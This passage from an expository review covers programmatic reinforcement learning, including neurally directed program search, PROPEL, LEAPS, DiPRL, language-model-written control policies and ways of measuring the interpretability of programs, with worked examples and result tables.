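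This search is also wasteful. *Searching for Programmatic Policies in Semantic Spaces* (2024) notes that much of the effort goes into testing programs that look different but represent the same policy, such as two that differ only in the order of conditions joined by "and". Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026), in *DiPRL*, add that the search discards the individual experiences from each test run and needs a separate method for setting the constants.

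Verma and colleagues' method, neurally directed program search (NDPS), uses a neural network as a guide. They first train the network to drive with Deep Deterministic Policy Gradients (DDPG), a reinforcement learning algorithm for actions that can take any value in a range. This network, called the oracle, can supply an action for any history. If e is a program, N the oracle and H a collection of histories, the distance between program and oracle is

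d(e,N) = Σ_{h∈H} ‖e(h) − N(h)‖

Suppose the oracle's accelerator values for three histories are 0.20, 0 and 0.50, and a program's are 0.16, 0 and 0.10. The distance between them is 0.04 + 0 + 0.40 = 0.44, almost all from the third history. Because each moment of driving contributes separately, the distance is a much more informative score than the reward for a whole lap.

The search then goes as follows:

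1. The oracle drives one lap, and NDPS records the sensor readings and the oracle's actions.
2. NDPS generates a pool of programs that imitate those actions closely, lets each one drive and starts with the one that earns the most reward.
3. The current program drives a lap. NDPS asks the oracle what it would have done at each point and adds the answers to the collection.
4. NDPS creates templates, which are programs similar to the current one but with blanks instead of constants. It does this by deleting parts of the program and regrowing them from the sketch, trying shorter versions first.
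5. It fills in the blanks with the constants that bring each template closest to the oracle. The tool for this is Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results of earlier trials to choose which values to try next.
6. The program with the smallest distance drives a lap. If it earns more reward than the previous program, NDPS returns to step 3. Otherwise it stops and outputs the previous program.

Step 3 is necessary because a good oracle never gets into some of the situations where a program needs correction. If the oracle never drifts towards a wall, its lap contains no examples of steering away from one.

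NDPS uses imitation to find candidate programs but keeps or rejects them based on their reward, so the final program may drive quite differently from the oracle.

### Lap times and driving style

Verma and colleagues ran NDPS on Aalborg and an easier track, CG-Speedway-1. They also removed one part of the method at a time, with a limit of 12 hours for each search. These are the average lap times in minutes and seconds:

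| Driver | CG-Speedway-1 | Aalborg |
|---|---|---|
| Neural agent | 0:54.27 | 1:49.66 |
| NDPS program | 1:01.56 | 2:38.87 |
| Without if-then-else | 1:01.60 | 2:45.13 |
| Without an oracle | 2:07.09 | No program finished |
| Without added histories | No program finished | No program finished |
| Without a sketch | No program finished | No program finished |

The program was 13% slower than the neural agent on the easier track and 45% slower on Aalborg. Good results required the oracle, the added histories and the sketch.

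The conditional branches helped much less. On CG-Speedway-1 they saved 0.04 seconds per lap, which is not surprising, since the condition in that track's accelerator program is true only on a strip a tenth as wide as the one for Aalborg. Verma and colleagues had set NDPS to choose the program with fewer branches when lap times were within a second of each other, so it should have chosen the version without a branch for CG-Speedway-1. On Aalborg the branches saved about 6 seconds, but the two versions came from separate searches, so differences in their constants may explain part of the gain.

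The programs steered more smoothly than the neural agents. On CG-Speedway-1, the standard deviation of the steering commands was 0.13 for the program and 0.60 for the neural agent. On Aalborg, it was 0.25 for the program and 0.90 for the neural agent. These differences show that the programs do not accurately describe the networks that guided them.

To test how the drivers coped with faulty equipment, Verma and colleagues randomly blocked the engine-speed and track-position sensors. They chose these because the programs depend on them. The table gives the distance each driver covered before crashing:

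| Track | Chance of blocking | Neural agent | NDPS program |
|---|---|---|---|
| CG-Speedway-1 | 50% | 21 m | 1,976 m |
| CG-Speedway-1 | 90% | 17 m | 200 m |
| Aalborg | 50% | 71 m | 1,477 m |
| Aalborg | 90% | 20 m | 287 m |

The programs got much further, even though the test was hard on them. A reader can tell from the code that a fault in any of the other 27 sensors couldn't affect them.

In three simpler control games, the method for setting the constants made a large difference. In CartPole, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and an average score of 195 counts as solving the game. The neural agent scored 198. The best program scored 143 with Bayesian optimisation and 183 with a constraint solver, which searches for values that satisfy a set of logical conditions. The solver suits games with only two or three possible actions, but it was too slow for racing.

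NDPS also depends heavily on its oracle. *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Le and colleagues, 2019), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, reports 25 runs of NDPS on each of five tracks. On each track, the programs crashed in the same share of runs as the neural agents, from 24% on the easiest to 92% on the hardest. The follow-up's own method, PROPEL, alternates between improving a policy with a neural network and turning the result back into a program. Starting from a simple hand-written controller, PROPEL reduced the crash rate to between 4% and 16%.

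### Proving what a program will do

A test drive covers only the situations that arise during it. Formal verification proves that a program has a property for every input that meets certain conditions. Verma and colleagues could verify their programs with standard tools, but not their neural agent. Its network, which had three layers of 600 units each and some smaller ones, was too large for the neural network verifiers then available to handle in a reasonable time.

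One proof concerns the smoothness of the accelerator program. If the engine speed has changed by less than 0.006 in total over the last six readings, the accelerator output changes by less than 0.49 from one step to the next. The constants in the code are enough to check this by hand:

| Source of change | Largest possible change |
|---|---|
| Derivative term | 48.79 × 0.006 = 0.293 |
| Proportional term | 3.97 × 0.006 = 0.024 |
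| Integral term | Less than 0.001 |
| Entering or leaving the centre strip | 0.161 |
| Total | About 0.48 |

A similar claim about steering fails this check. The claim is that steering changes by at most 0.11 when the track position has changed by less than 0.006 in total. But after a series of steady readings, a jump of 0.005 would change the output of either published steering program by more than 0.2. At least one of the published numbers therefore seems to be wrong. Readers could not have noticed this if the policy had been a neural network.

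Verma and colleagues also proved that the accelerator output stays between −54.53 and 53.03 when the sensor readings are in their normal ranges. They acknowledge that this bound is of little use in TORCS, which already cuts off values outside the permitted range. For a similar program from PROPEL, an automated solver proved a smoothness property in 0.49 seconds.

These proofs cover only the program's output. Proving that the car stays on the road would also require a mathematical model of the car and the track. Hu and colleagues warn that people may trust a policy too much because its code is readable, though even a short program can fail in situations unlike those in its training.

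### Do programs cope better with new tracks?

Verma and colleagues found that the programs could drive on tracks not used in training. They tested each program and neural agent on two new tracks about as difficult as its training track. The programs finished all four tracks, and the neural agents crashed on all of them.

The 2019 follow-up tested this more widely by running drivers trained on each of five tracks on the other four, for 20 combinations in total. At least half of the PROPEL programs finished a lap in 10 of these combinations, while at least half of the neural agents did so in only 2. However, most of the neural agents trained on the two hardest tracks had failed even on their own track, and those agents account for 8 of the 20 combinations. Among the other 12, at least half of the PROPEL programs finished in 5 combinations, and at least half of the neural agents in 2.

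Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, suspected that the programs coped better with new tracks because they drove more slowly. To test this, they trained neural agents with a more cautious reward:

r = V (β cos θ − |sin θ| − |d|)

V is the car's speed, θ is the angle between the car and the road, and d is the distance from the centre line. The original reward has β = 1, and the cautious one has β = 0.5. For a car pointing straight along the road, the formula reduces to V(β − |d|). If the edge of the road is at |d| = 1, the original reward increases with speed anywhere on the road. The cautious reward increases with speed only in the inner half of the road and decreases with speed in the outer half.

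The table compares the new agents' lap times with the results from 2018:

| Track | NDPS program | Neural agent, original reward | Neural agent, cautious reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| CG-Speedway-1 (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 |
| CG track 2 | 1:40 | Crashed | 1:48 (10 of 13 agents finished) |
| E-Road | 1:51 | Crashed | 1:54 (9 of 13) |
| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 |
| Alpine 2 | 3:16 | Crashed | 3:13 (4 of 4) |
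| Ruudskogen | 3:19 | Crashed | 2:46 (4 of 4) |

Neural agents can therefore generalize to new tracks too. Those trained on Aalborg drove faster than the program on both of their new tracks.

The table leaves out the agents that never learned to complete their training track, which were 17 of 30 on CG-Speedway-1 and 11 of 15 on Aalborg. Rajabpour and colleagues also took the results for the original reward from the 2018 paper, which had only three agents per track, instead of training new agents. Other differences in training may therefore have contributed to the improvement. Rajabpour and colleagues suggest that a faster program would also crash on new tracks if the search found one, but they didn't test this.

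The 2019 results give some support to the idea that speed is the cause. The hand-written controller that PROPEL started from was by far the slowest driver and did not crash on any of the five tracks. When PROPEL produced decision trees instead of PID programs, the trees were faster on all five training tracks but succeeded in only 5 of the 20 combinations, half as many as the PID programs. The trees also differ in form, so speed may not be the only reason.

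### Different inputs

In another well-known comparison, the programs had an advantage because they received less information than the neural networks. In Karel, a simulated robot moves around a grid, and the policy language lets a program check only the cells next to the robot. Earlier researchers had compared such programs with neural networks that received the whole grid as input. They trained both on grids of at most 12 by 12 cells and tested them on grids of 100 by 100.

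Rajabpour and colleagues trained a simple network that received only the information available to the programs, plus the robot's last action. The last action helps because the surroundings can look the same when the robot is going up a staircase as when it is going down. These are the average scores on the large grids, where 1 is the maximum:

| Task | Programs | Network with the whole grid | Network with nearby cells and last action |
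|---|---|---|---|
| Climbing stairs | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Escaping a maze | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Topping off markers | 0.21 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| Visiting four corners | 0.45 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Harvesting | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |

A robot that sees only nearby cells can learn a rule such as following the right-hand wall, which works in a maze of any size. The policy language restricted the programs to such rules, and limiting the network's input had much the same effect.

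The results were less clear for a task in which a car has to leave a parking space, where the test spaces were tighter than those in training. On average, programs succeeded in 26% of attempts in training and 16% in the test, while neural agents fell from 86% to 18%. Two of the 30 programs, but none of the 15 neural agents, solved all 100 test cases.

In a 2026 version of the paper, *Revisiting OOD Generalization in Programmatic RL*, Rajabpour and colleagues propose two conditions for a policy to work in new situations. The language or network must be able to express a policy that works there, and the training method must be able to find it. They argue that the programs and networks in the earlier studies could express similar policies, and that training the networks only required a different reward or different inputs to find the good ones.

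Programs should have a clearer advantage when a task needs an algorithm that networks struggle to learn. Rajabpour and colleagues built mazes with corridors so wide that following a wall is no longer enough. A language model wrote and revised policies in Python, and after 21 rounds it produced breadth-first search, which explores all routes step by step until it reaches the goal. The program solved every test maze, including ones with 25 times the area of the training mazes. A neural network with memory scored about 0.1 out of 1 on average at both sizes.

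This comparison is weaker than it looks. Rajabpour and colleagues describe a task in which the agent senses only nearby cells, but their program reads the positions of all the walls and the goal. The program also came from a single run of the search, while the network's result is an average over 30 runs.

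## How have later methods found programs for harder tasks?

Neurally directed program search needed a trained network, a hand-written sketch and up to 12 hours to find a short driving program. Later methods drop some of these requirements or handle tasks that need longer programs. They differ mainly in what guides the search: a network to imitate, a learned map of programs, gradients, or a language model that writes code.

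### Imitating a network

VIPER, which Osbert Bastani, Yewen Pu and Armando Solar-Lezama introduced in 2018, fits a decision tree to a trained network. Like neurally directed program search, it collects the network's actions for the states that the tree itself reaches, and refits the tree to them. The earlier method counts only how far the two actions differ, but VIPER also considers how much a mistake would cost, by giving each state the weight

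w(s) = max_a Q(s,a) − min_a Q(s,a)

On the barrier track, swerving is worth 90 and keeping to the lane is worth 81, so the state has a weight of 9. On an open straight where both actions are worth 90, the weight is 0. A tree too small to copy every decision will therefore copy the one at the barrier first.

Hu and colleagues tested VIPER as a baseline for DiPRL, using trees at most six levels deep and networks trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. In CartPole, the tree matched its network's perfect score of 500. In DoorKey, where the agent must fetch a key and open a door, the tree scored 0.55 and the network 0.97. In Lunar Lander, the tree scored 164 and the network 283.

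VIPER's teacher stays the same throughout, so it may rely on behaviour that no small tree can copy. PROPEL, the follow-up to neurally directed program search, trains the teacher and the program together. It adds a neural network f, scaled down by a factor λ, to the current program g:

h(s) = g(s) + λ f(s)

Gradient steps train the network f to raise the reward while the program g stays fixed. PROPEL then searches for the program that best imitates the combined policy h, a step called projection, and starts again from that program. If the program steers by 0.20 in a bend and the network adds 0.05, the next program's target is 0.25. Projection usually loses part of the improvement, but h never gets far from what a program can do. This helps explain why PROPEL's racing programs crashed so much less often than those of the earlier method.

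### Searching a learned space of programs

The racing programs all followed a template that suited driving. In *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies*, Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues (2021) wanted a method that needs neither a template nor a network to imitate. They used Karel, the grid world from the previous section. Its language has loops, five actions (move, turn left, turn right, and put down or pick up a marker) and five perceptions for detecting markers and clear neighbouring cells.

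This invented program finds a marker in a maze. Indentation replaces the language's brackets:

```
while noMarkerPresent
    ifelse rightIsClear
        turnRight
        move
    else
        ifelse frontIsClear
            move
        else
            turnLeft
```

The robot keeps its right side to the wall. It turns right whenever it can, otherwise goes straight, and turns left if both ways are blocked. The loop ends when the robot stands on a marker. The code also shows that the rule fails in a wide open space, where the right side is always clear and the robot circles through the same four cells forever.

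Finding such a program word by word is hard because most small changes break it. Trivedi and colleagues' method, LEAPS, first builds a space in which small steps have small effects. An encoder network turns a program into a list of numbers, which is a point in the space, and a decoder network turns the point back into a program. The researchers generated 50,000 random programs, unrelated to any task, and trained both networks on 35,000 of them.

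Training also places programs with the same behaviour close together, even if their text differs, such as "repeat 2: move" and "move, move". One of the training goals measures the share of steps before the decoded program's actions first differ from the original's. If the original moves, moves, turns left and moves, and the decoded program turns right instead of left, the score is 2/4, even though the last actions agree.

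To solve a task, LEAPS searches this space with the cross-entropy method:

1. Sample a batch of points.
2. Decode each one into a program.
3. Run the programs and record their rewards.
4. Shift the sampling towards the points that earned the most, and repeat.

LEAPS uses the same space for every task. It produced the Karel programs that Rajabpour and colleagues compared with networks on large grids, including the programs that failed at harvesting.

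In *Hierarchical Programmatic Reinforcement Learning via Learning to Compose Programs*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2023) identify two causes of such failures. LEAPS can hardly produce programs longer or more complex than its random examples, which averaged about 18 symbols. It also scores a program only by its total reward, so a good first half gets no credit if the second half fails.

Their successor, HPRL, trains another network, the meta-policy, to choose a point in the space, run the decoded program for up to 100 actions, and choose the next point based on the result. Each short program gets the reward it earned, and the full sequence can be longer than any program in the examples. HPRL beat all its baselines on the original Karel tasks and consistently beat LEAPS on a harder set. But the network chooses each short program based on the current state, so a different starting layout could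 produce a different sequence. The printed program therefore explains one run but doesn't include the network's rule for choosing its parts.

### Making a soft program discrete

Gradients would make the search more efficient, but the yes-or-no tests in a program give them little to work with. Wenjie Qiu and He Zhu's π-PRL (2022) replaces each test with a gradual one. If the tested expression has the value x, the policy gives the "if" branch the weight

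σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^{−x})

and the "else" branch the rest. For x = 0.5 the weights are 62% and 38%. The structure of the program is soft too. Wherever the grammar allows either an action or another if-then-else, the policy assigns a probability to each. Training therefore improves a blend of many programs, and π-PRL has to pick one of them at the end. It keeps the most probable structure and makes every test a strict yes or no.

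Suppose the blend gives 60% to a short program and 40% to a longer one. Keeping the short one throws away 40% of the trained policy, and the short program may have worked well only in combination with the other. Hu and colleagues show that the expected return changes by

m × E[Q_keep − Q_del] / (1 − γ)

where m is the discarded share, and Q_keep and Q_del are the average Q-values of the actions from the kept and discarded parts. If m is 0.4, the discarded part's actions are worth 5 more on average and γ is 0.9, the loss is 0.4 × 5 / 0.1 = 20.

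The loss can be severe in practice. These are average rewards over three runs for a running robot that has to clear hurdles and a four-legged robot in a maze:

| Policy | Hurdles | Maze |
|---|---|---|
| π-PRL, soft blend | 250 | 363 |
| π-PRL, after picking one program | −849 | −506 |
| π-PRL, after further training | −444 | −224 |
| DiPRL | 724 | 220 |
| Neural network (PPO) | −780 | −657 |

Further training recovered only part of the loss, because the branches that the program needed were gone.

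DiPRL makes the blend settle on one structure while it is still learning. It adds a penalty for the entropy of the structure, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread:

H = −Σ_d p_d ln p_d

Here p_d is the probability of a program of depth d, and the language allows only one structure for each depth. A 60/40 split between two depths has an entropy H of 0.67, and a 99/1 split has an entropy of 0.06. Hu and colleagues prove that the discarded share m is never larger than H, so low entropy means little structure is lost. A weak penalty leaves the probability spread across depths, while a strong one commits the search to a poor program before it has tried the alternatives, so DiPRL adjusts the strength during training.

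The bound in the proof covers only the effect of discarding structure. It leaves out the further change to the policy from turning a 62% "if" into a definite one. In the maze, DiPRL's program still scored well below π-PRL's soft blend.

For CartPole, DiPRL found a program with a single test that earns the maximum score:

```
if −0.16 − 0.31 × position − 2.1 × velocity
   − 6.6 × angle − 2.3 × angular velocity > 0
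then Left else Right
```

If the cart and pole are still and the pole leans 0.1 radians to the right, the sum is −0.82, so the cart moves right to get back under the pole. With the same lean to the left, the sum is 0.50 and the cart moves left. DiPRL also scored close to the neural network in DoorKey (0.95 against 0.97) and Lunar Lander (260 against 283), without imitating a network. But its language has no loops, so it could not express the Karel program above.

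### Combining rules that people already use

The same three researchers took a different approach to job shop scheduling, where each job is a series of operations on particular machines and the aim is to finish all the jobs as early as possible. Factories often use simple rules to choose the next operation, such as taking the one with the shortest processing time. *Scheduling That Speaks* (Hu, Zhang and Baier, 2026) presents ProRL, which searches for programs that switch between five such rules. The programs' tests use five quantities that a factory manager would understand, such as the share of machines that are free.

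ProRL creates variants of the current program by deleting a random part and regrowing it from the grammar. For each variant, it uses Bayesian optimisation to search for the constants that produce the shortest schedules. The best program becomes the starting point for the next round. ProRL optimises schedule length directly, whereas neurally directed program search used Bayesian optimisation to match a network's actions.

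One of its programs is

```
if 1.00 + 0.79 LD − 0.84 AM + 1.20 AO − 0.84 JD − 1.84 ST > 0
then take the job with the most work remaining
else if −1.11 − 0.24 LD + 1.66 AM + 1.35 AO − 1.98 JD + 1.46 ST > 0
then take the job with the fewest operations remaining
else take the shortest operation
```

AM is the share of machines that are available, and AO is the share of operations that are available. LD measures how balanced the machine loads are, JD how balanced the jobs' remaining times are, and ST how balanced the shortest remaining operations are. If all five are 0.5, the first sum is 0.235 and the program picks the job with the most work left. If ST rises to 0.9, the first sum falls to −0.50, the second is 0.60, and the program switches to the job with the fewest operations left.

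The table shows how much longer the schedules took than the best known ones:

| Problem set | Best single rule | PPO choosing among the rules | ProRL | Conventional solver, one hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 jobs, 15 machines (DMU) | 22.8% | 23.3% | 13.4% | 1.8% |
| 50 jobs, 15 machines (TA) | 15.5% | 14.0% | 5.8% | 0.0% |
| 100 jobs, 20 machines (TA) | 7.7% | 7.1% | 1.0% | 3.9% |

On the TA problems, ProRL trained for about 22 minutes on average and PPO for 77. With only 100 trial schedules, which took about 50 seconds, ProRL reached a gap of 4.2% on the largest problems. PPO may have performed poorly because the reward arrives only when the schedule is finished, while ProRL doesn't need to evaluate individual steps. Some neural methods that build or improve schedules directly did better than ProRL on the smaller problems. ProRL and PPO trained separately on each problem, so these scores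 don't show how well one program would handle new orders.

### From pixels to objects

A program can refer to a machine's load or a pole's angle because the task supplies these as numbers. An Atari game supplies an image, and a rule about the brightness of pixel 3,172 would be no easier to understand than a network's weights. Most programs for such games therefore rely on a separate detector, which turns each frame into a list of objects. The widely used tool OCAtari gives each object's type, position, size and velocity. The program can then use expressions such as `ball.y`, the ball's height on the screen. The policy includes both the detector and the program, so reading the program's code doesn't show how the detector identifies objects.

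The program can also process the image itself. The agents in *Think Offline, Act in Real Time* (2026) write programs that estimate what is on the screen during play. This removes the need for a separate detector, but the program must then do a task that people find hard to put into rules.

### Programs written by language models

The searches described so far start with random programs or a simple hand-written one. A language model is trained on a lot of code, so it can suggest a sensible controller as the starting program. It can also revise a program using a record of what went wrong, which is far more informative than a score.

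Kuang, Rong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Game-Playing Agents with Generative Code Optimization*, applied this to three Atari games, with OCAtari as the detector. People wrote the outline of a Python program, including a description of what each function should do. In each of 20 rounds, the program played a short run (400 steps in Pong). The language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then used a trace of the functions' inputs and outputs and a comment on the score in a much longer game to rewrite the functions. Without feedback from the longer game, the best Pong score was 7, compared with 21 for the full method.

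The final Pong program predicts where the ball will reach the paddle, which is at x = 140. If the ball is at x = 80 and y = 150 and moves 4 pixels across and 5 down per step, it needs (140 − 80) / 4 = 15 steps and would reach y = 225. The bottom wall is at 190, so the program reflects the path and aims for 380 − 225 = 155. The code doesn't check whether the ball is approaching. When the ball moves away, the number of steps is negative, and the program calculates where the ball came from. This is evidently harmless in Pong, since the program scores 21, the highest possible score.

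The table gives scores with training times in brackets:

| Game | Program | DQN | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 (43 min) | 20 (10 h 6 min) | 19 (2 h 24 min) |
| Breakout | 353 (1 h 31 min) | 302 (26 h 54 min) | 443 (3 h 8 min) |
| Space Invaders | 1,200 (36 min) | 1,383 (26 h 52 min) | 939 (5 h 39 min) |

The programs are competitive with the neural networks, but the comparison favours them in two ways. They received object positions and human hints, such as the value of digging a tunnel in Breakout, whereas the networks had to learn everything from pixels. The times also depend on the software. Kuang and colleagues note that a highly optimised neural method, running 32 copies of the game at once, can score about 450 in Breakout in 33 minutes, beating the program on both score and time.

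A language model can also work with a whole population of programs. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal LLM-Assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies*, keep a pool of 16. Each comes with its score, a short statement of its strategy and a picture of its behaviour, such as the path of a spacecraft. The method, MLES, repeatedly selects programs from the pool, favouring those with high scores, and gives the language model one of four instructions:

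- Write a program with a fundamentally different strategy.
- Find what several good programs have in common and build on it.
- Use the picture to find a fault in the behaviour and correct the logic.
- Use the picture to adjust important constants.

MLES then runs the new program and keeps the best 16. These are the average scores over five searches, with the same number of practice episodes for every method:

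| Method | Lunar Lander, training | Lunar Lander, test | Car Racing, training | Car Racing, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLES | 1.090 | 0.819 | 98.1 | 96.4 |
| Same search without pictures | 1.053 | 0.776 | 89.8 | 79.3 |
| PPO | 1.032 | 0.846 | 99.2 | 94.5 |
| DQN | 1.017 | 0.508 | 79.8 | 71.7 |

In Lunar Lander, a score above 1 means that every landing succeeded. All the methods scored above 1 on the five training landings, but none did on the ten test landings. The pictures made the most difference in Car Racing, where the total score doesn't show at which bend the car went wrong.

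Each search used 2,000 requests to GPT-4o-mini and began with a supplied program. Without that program, the Lunar Lander training score fell to 0.667. The newer GPT-5-mini reached 1.013 without a supplied program and matched GPT-4o-mini's score after 258 requests. The choice of language model can matter more than the details of the search.

### Tuning the constants separately

Language models are better at choosing the form of a controller than its exact numbers, so the search may discard a program with a good form because its constants are poor. In *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis*, Bosio, Guarrera and colleagues (2025) tune the numbers separately. Their system replaces every number in a new program with a placeholder, then runs 100 rounds of a simple optimiser that changes the numbers at random and keeps the changes that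 improve the reward. The search compares the program with others only after this tuning.

| Task | Language model alone | With tuned constants |
|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pendulum | 533 | 591 |
| Catching a ball in a cup | 575 | 755 |
| Two-legged running | 159 | 252 |
| Four-legged walking | 62 | 181 |
| Walking backwards (Unitree A1 robot) | 34 | 153 |

Tuning helped most on the robots with many joints. The searches used a small open language model and took 2 to 10 hours on two consumer graphics cards. Bosio and colleagues didn't train neural policies on these tasks, so the results show that tuning helps but not how the programs compare with deep reinforcement learning.

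The pendulum's motor is too weak to lift it directly, so when the pendulum is more than about 28 degrees from upright, the program builds up speed by pushing it in the direction it is already swinging. Closer to upright, the program pushes against both the lean and the motion. Tuning can leave misleading code in a program. For example, the ball-in-cup program tests whether a distance is greater than −12.071, which is always true.

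Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Code to Control*, also tested how much separate constants help when the task changes. Their programs for Flappy Bird, in which a bird must fly through gaps between pipes, worked unchanged under stronger gravity or with narrower gaps. In five cases where a program failed, refitting only the constants restored full survival in three and helped in the other two. Refitting wasn't enough when gravity was reversed, because the bird then needs a different rule.

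### Results from 2026

Ahmed and colleagues applied a similar method to six Atari games without tuning it separately for each. In Pong, an early program moved the paddle to the ball's current height and kept arriving late. Given the record of the game, the language model changed the target to the ball's height five steps ahead and halved the permitted error from 8 pixels to 4. The score rose from −8 to +18. This took 7 requests to the language model and about 25,000 steps of play.

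In three games, the programs scored higher than PPO networks trained for 20 million steps, and in three others, including Pong, they scored lower. They also chose an action in 11 microseconds, compared with 77 for PPO. These figures come from the best episode of each search, so they are weak evidence of how reliably the programs play. Revision is also erratic. In 28% of episodes, the score was more than a quarter lower than in the previous episode, so it is important to keep the best program found so far.

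A stronger result comes from Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?*. They gave a coding agent running GPT-6 Astra the source code of each task and let it write, test and revise a policy by itself. The finished program received the same observations as the neural agents and made no further use of the language model. It beat a standard neural method on 15 of 16 tasks, often after far less practice:

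| Task | Steps to reach the target, fastest neural method | Steps to reach the target, program |
|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 400,000 | 1,789 |
| StarCraft battle ("corridor") | 2,002,383 | 47,744 |
| Lunar Lander without wind | 1,100,000 | 20,316 |
| Two-legged walking | 633,333 | 529,773 |

The counts leave out the computing that the language model needed, so they measure experience and not total cost.

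This success did not depend mainly on access to the source code. Without the code, the agent's programs still solved all four grid tasks every time and won an average of 91.5% of the StarCraft battles. They won 96.2% with the code, while the neural method won 42.7%. The code helped more in two-legged walking, where it raised the average score from 236 to 296.

In *Compiled Agency*, Huang and Xiao (2026) also report that coding agents wrote full StarCraft II players that defeat every built-in opponent that doesn't cheat. But in *Code Evolution for Control* (2026), evolved programs earned less reward on average than neural policies. When Zhang and colleagues' agent had to work from recorded data alone, its programs averaged 60 on simulated locomotion, compared with 81 for the best neural method. On tasks with a robotic hand, they averaged 17, half the score of a network that simply imitated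 the recordings. Networks seem to keep their advantage in fine control of many joints.

The programs can also depend on details of their input. The DoorKey program succeeded every time with a view of 7 by 7 cells but never with 5 by 5, because it was written for a different data layout. The coding agent fixed this in one revision without further practice. In one StarCraft battle, however, a shorter sight range cut the win rate from 85% to 4%, and a revision didn't help. Neural agents trained with the shorter range won 95% of the time.

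Some of the programs that Zhang and colleagues print have rules that a reader can follow. In one StarCraft battle, a long-range unit retreats when the nearest close-combat enemy comes within a distance of 2.8, or 5.7 if the long-range unit has just fired. But a coding agent can write any kind of program. For a running robot with 10,000 recorded steps, it fitted a statistical model that predicts each action from similar recorded states. That policy is also a Python program, but its behaviour comes from the data rather than from rules that anyone could follow.

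## Can people read the resulting programs?

Verma and colleagues described their racing programs as human-readable but reported no test with readers. They wrote that interpretability "cannot be easily demonstrated via experiments" and offered the accelerator program as an example instead. Later researchers have tried to measure interpretability by calculating a score from the program or by asking people to use the program. Most of these measures concern simulatability, which is how well a person can work out a policy's action by following its description.

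### What makes a program hard to follow

Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, fit small decision trees to trained networks and convert them to Python. Their method, INTERPRETER, produced this program for Pong, shown here in a slightly simplified form:

```
if player.y − ball.y ≤ −0.59
    if ball.x ≤ −0.61 then up
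    else if player.y − ball.y ≤ −0.81 then down
    else stay
else
    if ball.x ≤ 0.05
        if enemy.y ≤ 0.25 then down
        else up
    else if player.y − ball.y > −0.43 and ball.x − ball.y > −0.20 then up
    else stay
```

Here x is a horizontal position and y a vertical one, both rescaled. Suppose the player's paddle is at y = 0.2 and the ball is at x = 0.5, y = 1.2. The first difference is 0.2 − 1.2 = −1.0, which is below −0.59. The ball's x is not below −0.61, but −1.0 is below −0.81, so the paddle moves down. This decision uses three of the program's seven comparisons, and other situations use between two and four.

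The same paper prints a longer program for Seaquest, with 14 comparisons. A tree with K leaves (the end points that give an action) has K − 1 comparisons, but if the tree is balanced, a reader needs only about log₂ K of them to find one action.

| Tree | Comparisons in the whole tree | Comparisons for one action |
|---|---|---|
| Pong program | 7 | 2 to 4 |
| Seaquest program | 14 | 3 to 6 |
| Balanced tree with 1,024 leaves | 1,023 | 10 |

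Anyone could trace how the largest tree chooses a single action, but hardly anyone could describe the policy after reading the whole tree. Tracing one action also takes longer when the tree is deep. If a tree with 1,024 leaves were as lopsided as possible, one action could take 1,023 comparisons.

Counting a program's comparisons doesn't measure how hard each one is to understand. The thresholds in the Pong program have no names, and because the positions are rescaled, a reader can't tell how far 0.59 is on the screen. The scheduling program of Hu and colleagues has familiar inputs and only two tests, but those tests contain 12 constants, and nothing in the code explains why one quantity is weighted 1.84 and another 0.79.

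INTERPRETER lets a test subtract one input from another, but the result does not always have a plain meaning. Kohler and colleagues argue that people can read it as a distance, which is true of the paddle's height minus the ball's height. One test in the Seaquest program, however, subtracts a submarine's earlier horizontal position from a shark's height, which is not a distance.

A program can choose the same actions as a human expert's rule and still be much harder to understand. In a farming example, an expert's rule for fertilizing maize gives doses of 27, 35 and 54 at 39, 45 and 80 days after sowing. INTERPRETER reproduced the rule's actions perfectly, but its program uses tests such as whether nitrogen minus days since planting is below −39.5.

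Even a program with clear instructions can be hard to predict over many steps. *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models* (Bashir, Bowling and Lelis, 2023) compares two programs for MicroRTS, a strategy game about gathering resources, building and fighting. The programs behave the same, though they appear to follow different strategies because only one gives training workers priority over everything else. The priority makes no difference because the player trains its workers in the opening, when it has no barracks to train other units and not yet enough resources to build one. To see that the programs are equivalent, a reader would need to know the game's rules and how many resources units and buildings require.

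### Scores that need no readers

The simplest readability scores count lines, comparisons or leaves. Using them means assuming that all lines are equally hard to read and that a reader has to go through the whole program.

*Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) drops the second assumption. Following the computer scientist Zachary Lipton, it distinguishes the effort of working out one action from the effort of reading the entire policy. It estimates the first by the time a computer takes to choose an action, and the second by the program's size in bytes.

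Both numbers depend on the software as well as the policy. A neural network library can do thousands of multiplications at once, but a human reader can't. So the researchers first "unfold" every policy into plain Python that does one operation at a time. Without this step, policies of the same type got almost the same score whatever their size.

They applied the method to about 40,000 policies that imitated trained networks. The policies were decision trees, linear formulas and very small neural networks. Trees were easier to follow than networks when measured by time, but when measured by bytes, a network could be easier to read than a tree with a similar number of parameters. The result for bytes agrees with Lipton's argument that a compact network may be easier to take in as a whole than a very deep tree.

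Both scores rest on the assumption that what is hard for a computer is hard for a person, but a processor multiplies 48.79 by −0.003 about as fast as it multiplies 2 by 3, and a person does not. The scores also don't measure whether names are meaningful. In the paper's own unfolded example, the inputs appear only as `s[0]` and `s[1]`. Loops are another problem because the unfolded program's length depends on the number of repetitions, so the short Karel program for following a wall could become very long. Kohler and colleagues support their method by pointing out that it agrees with earlier user studies, but those studies concerned models that classify data. The researchers did not test any of the 40,000 policies on people.

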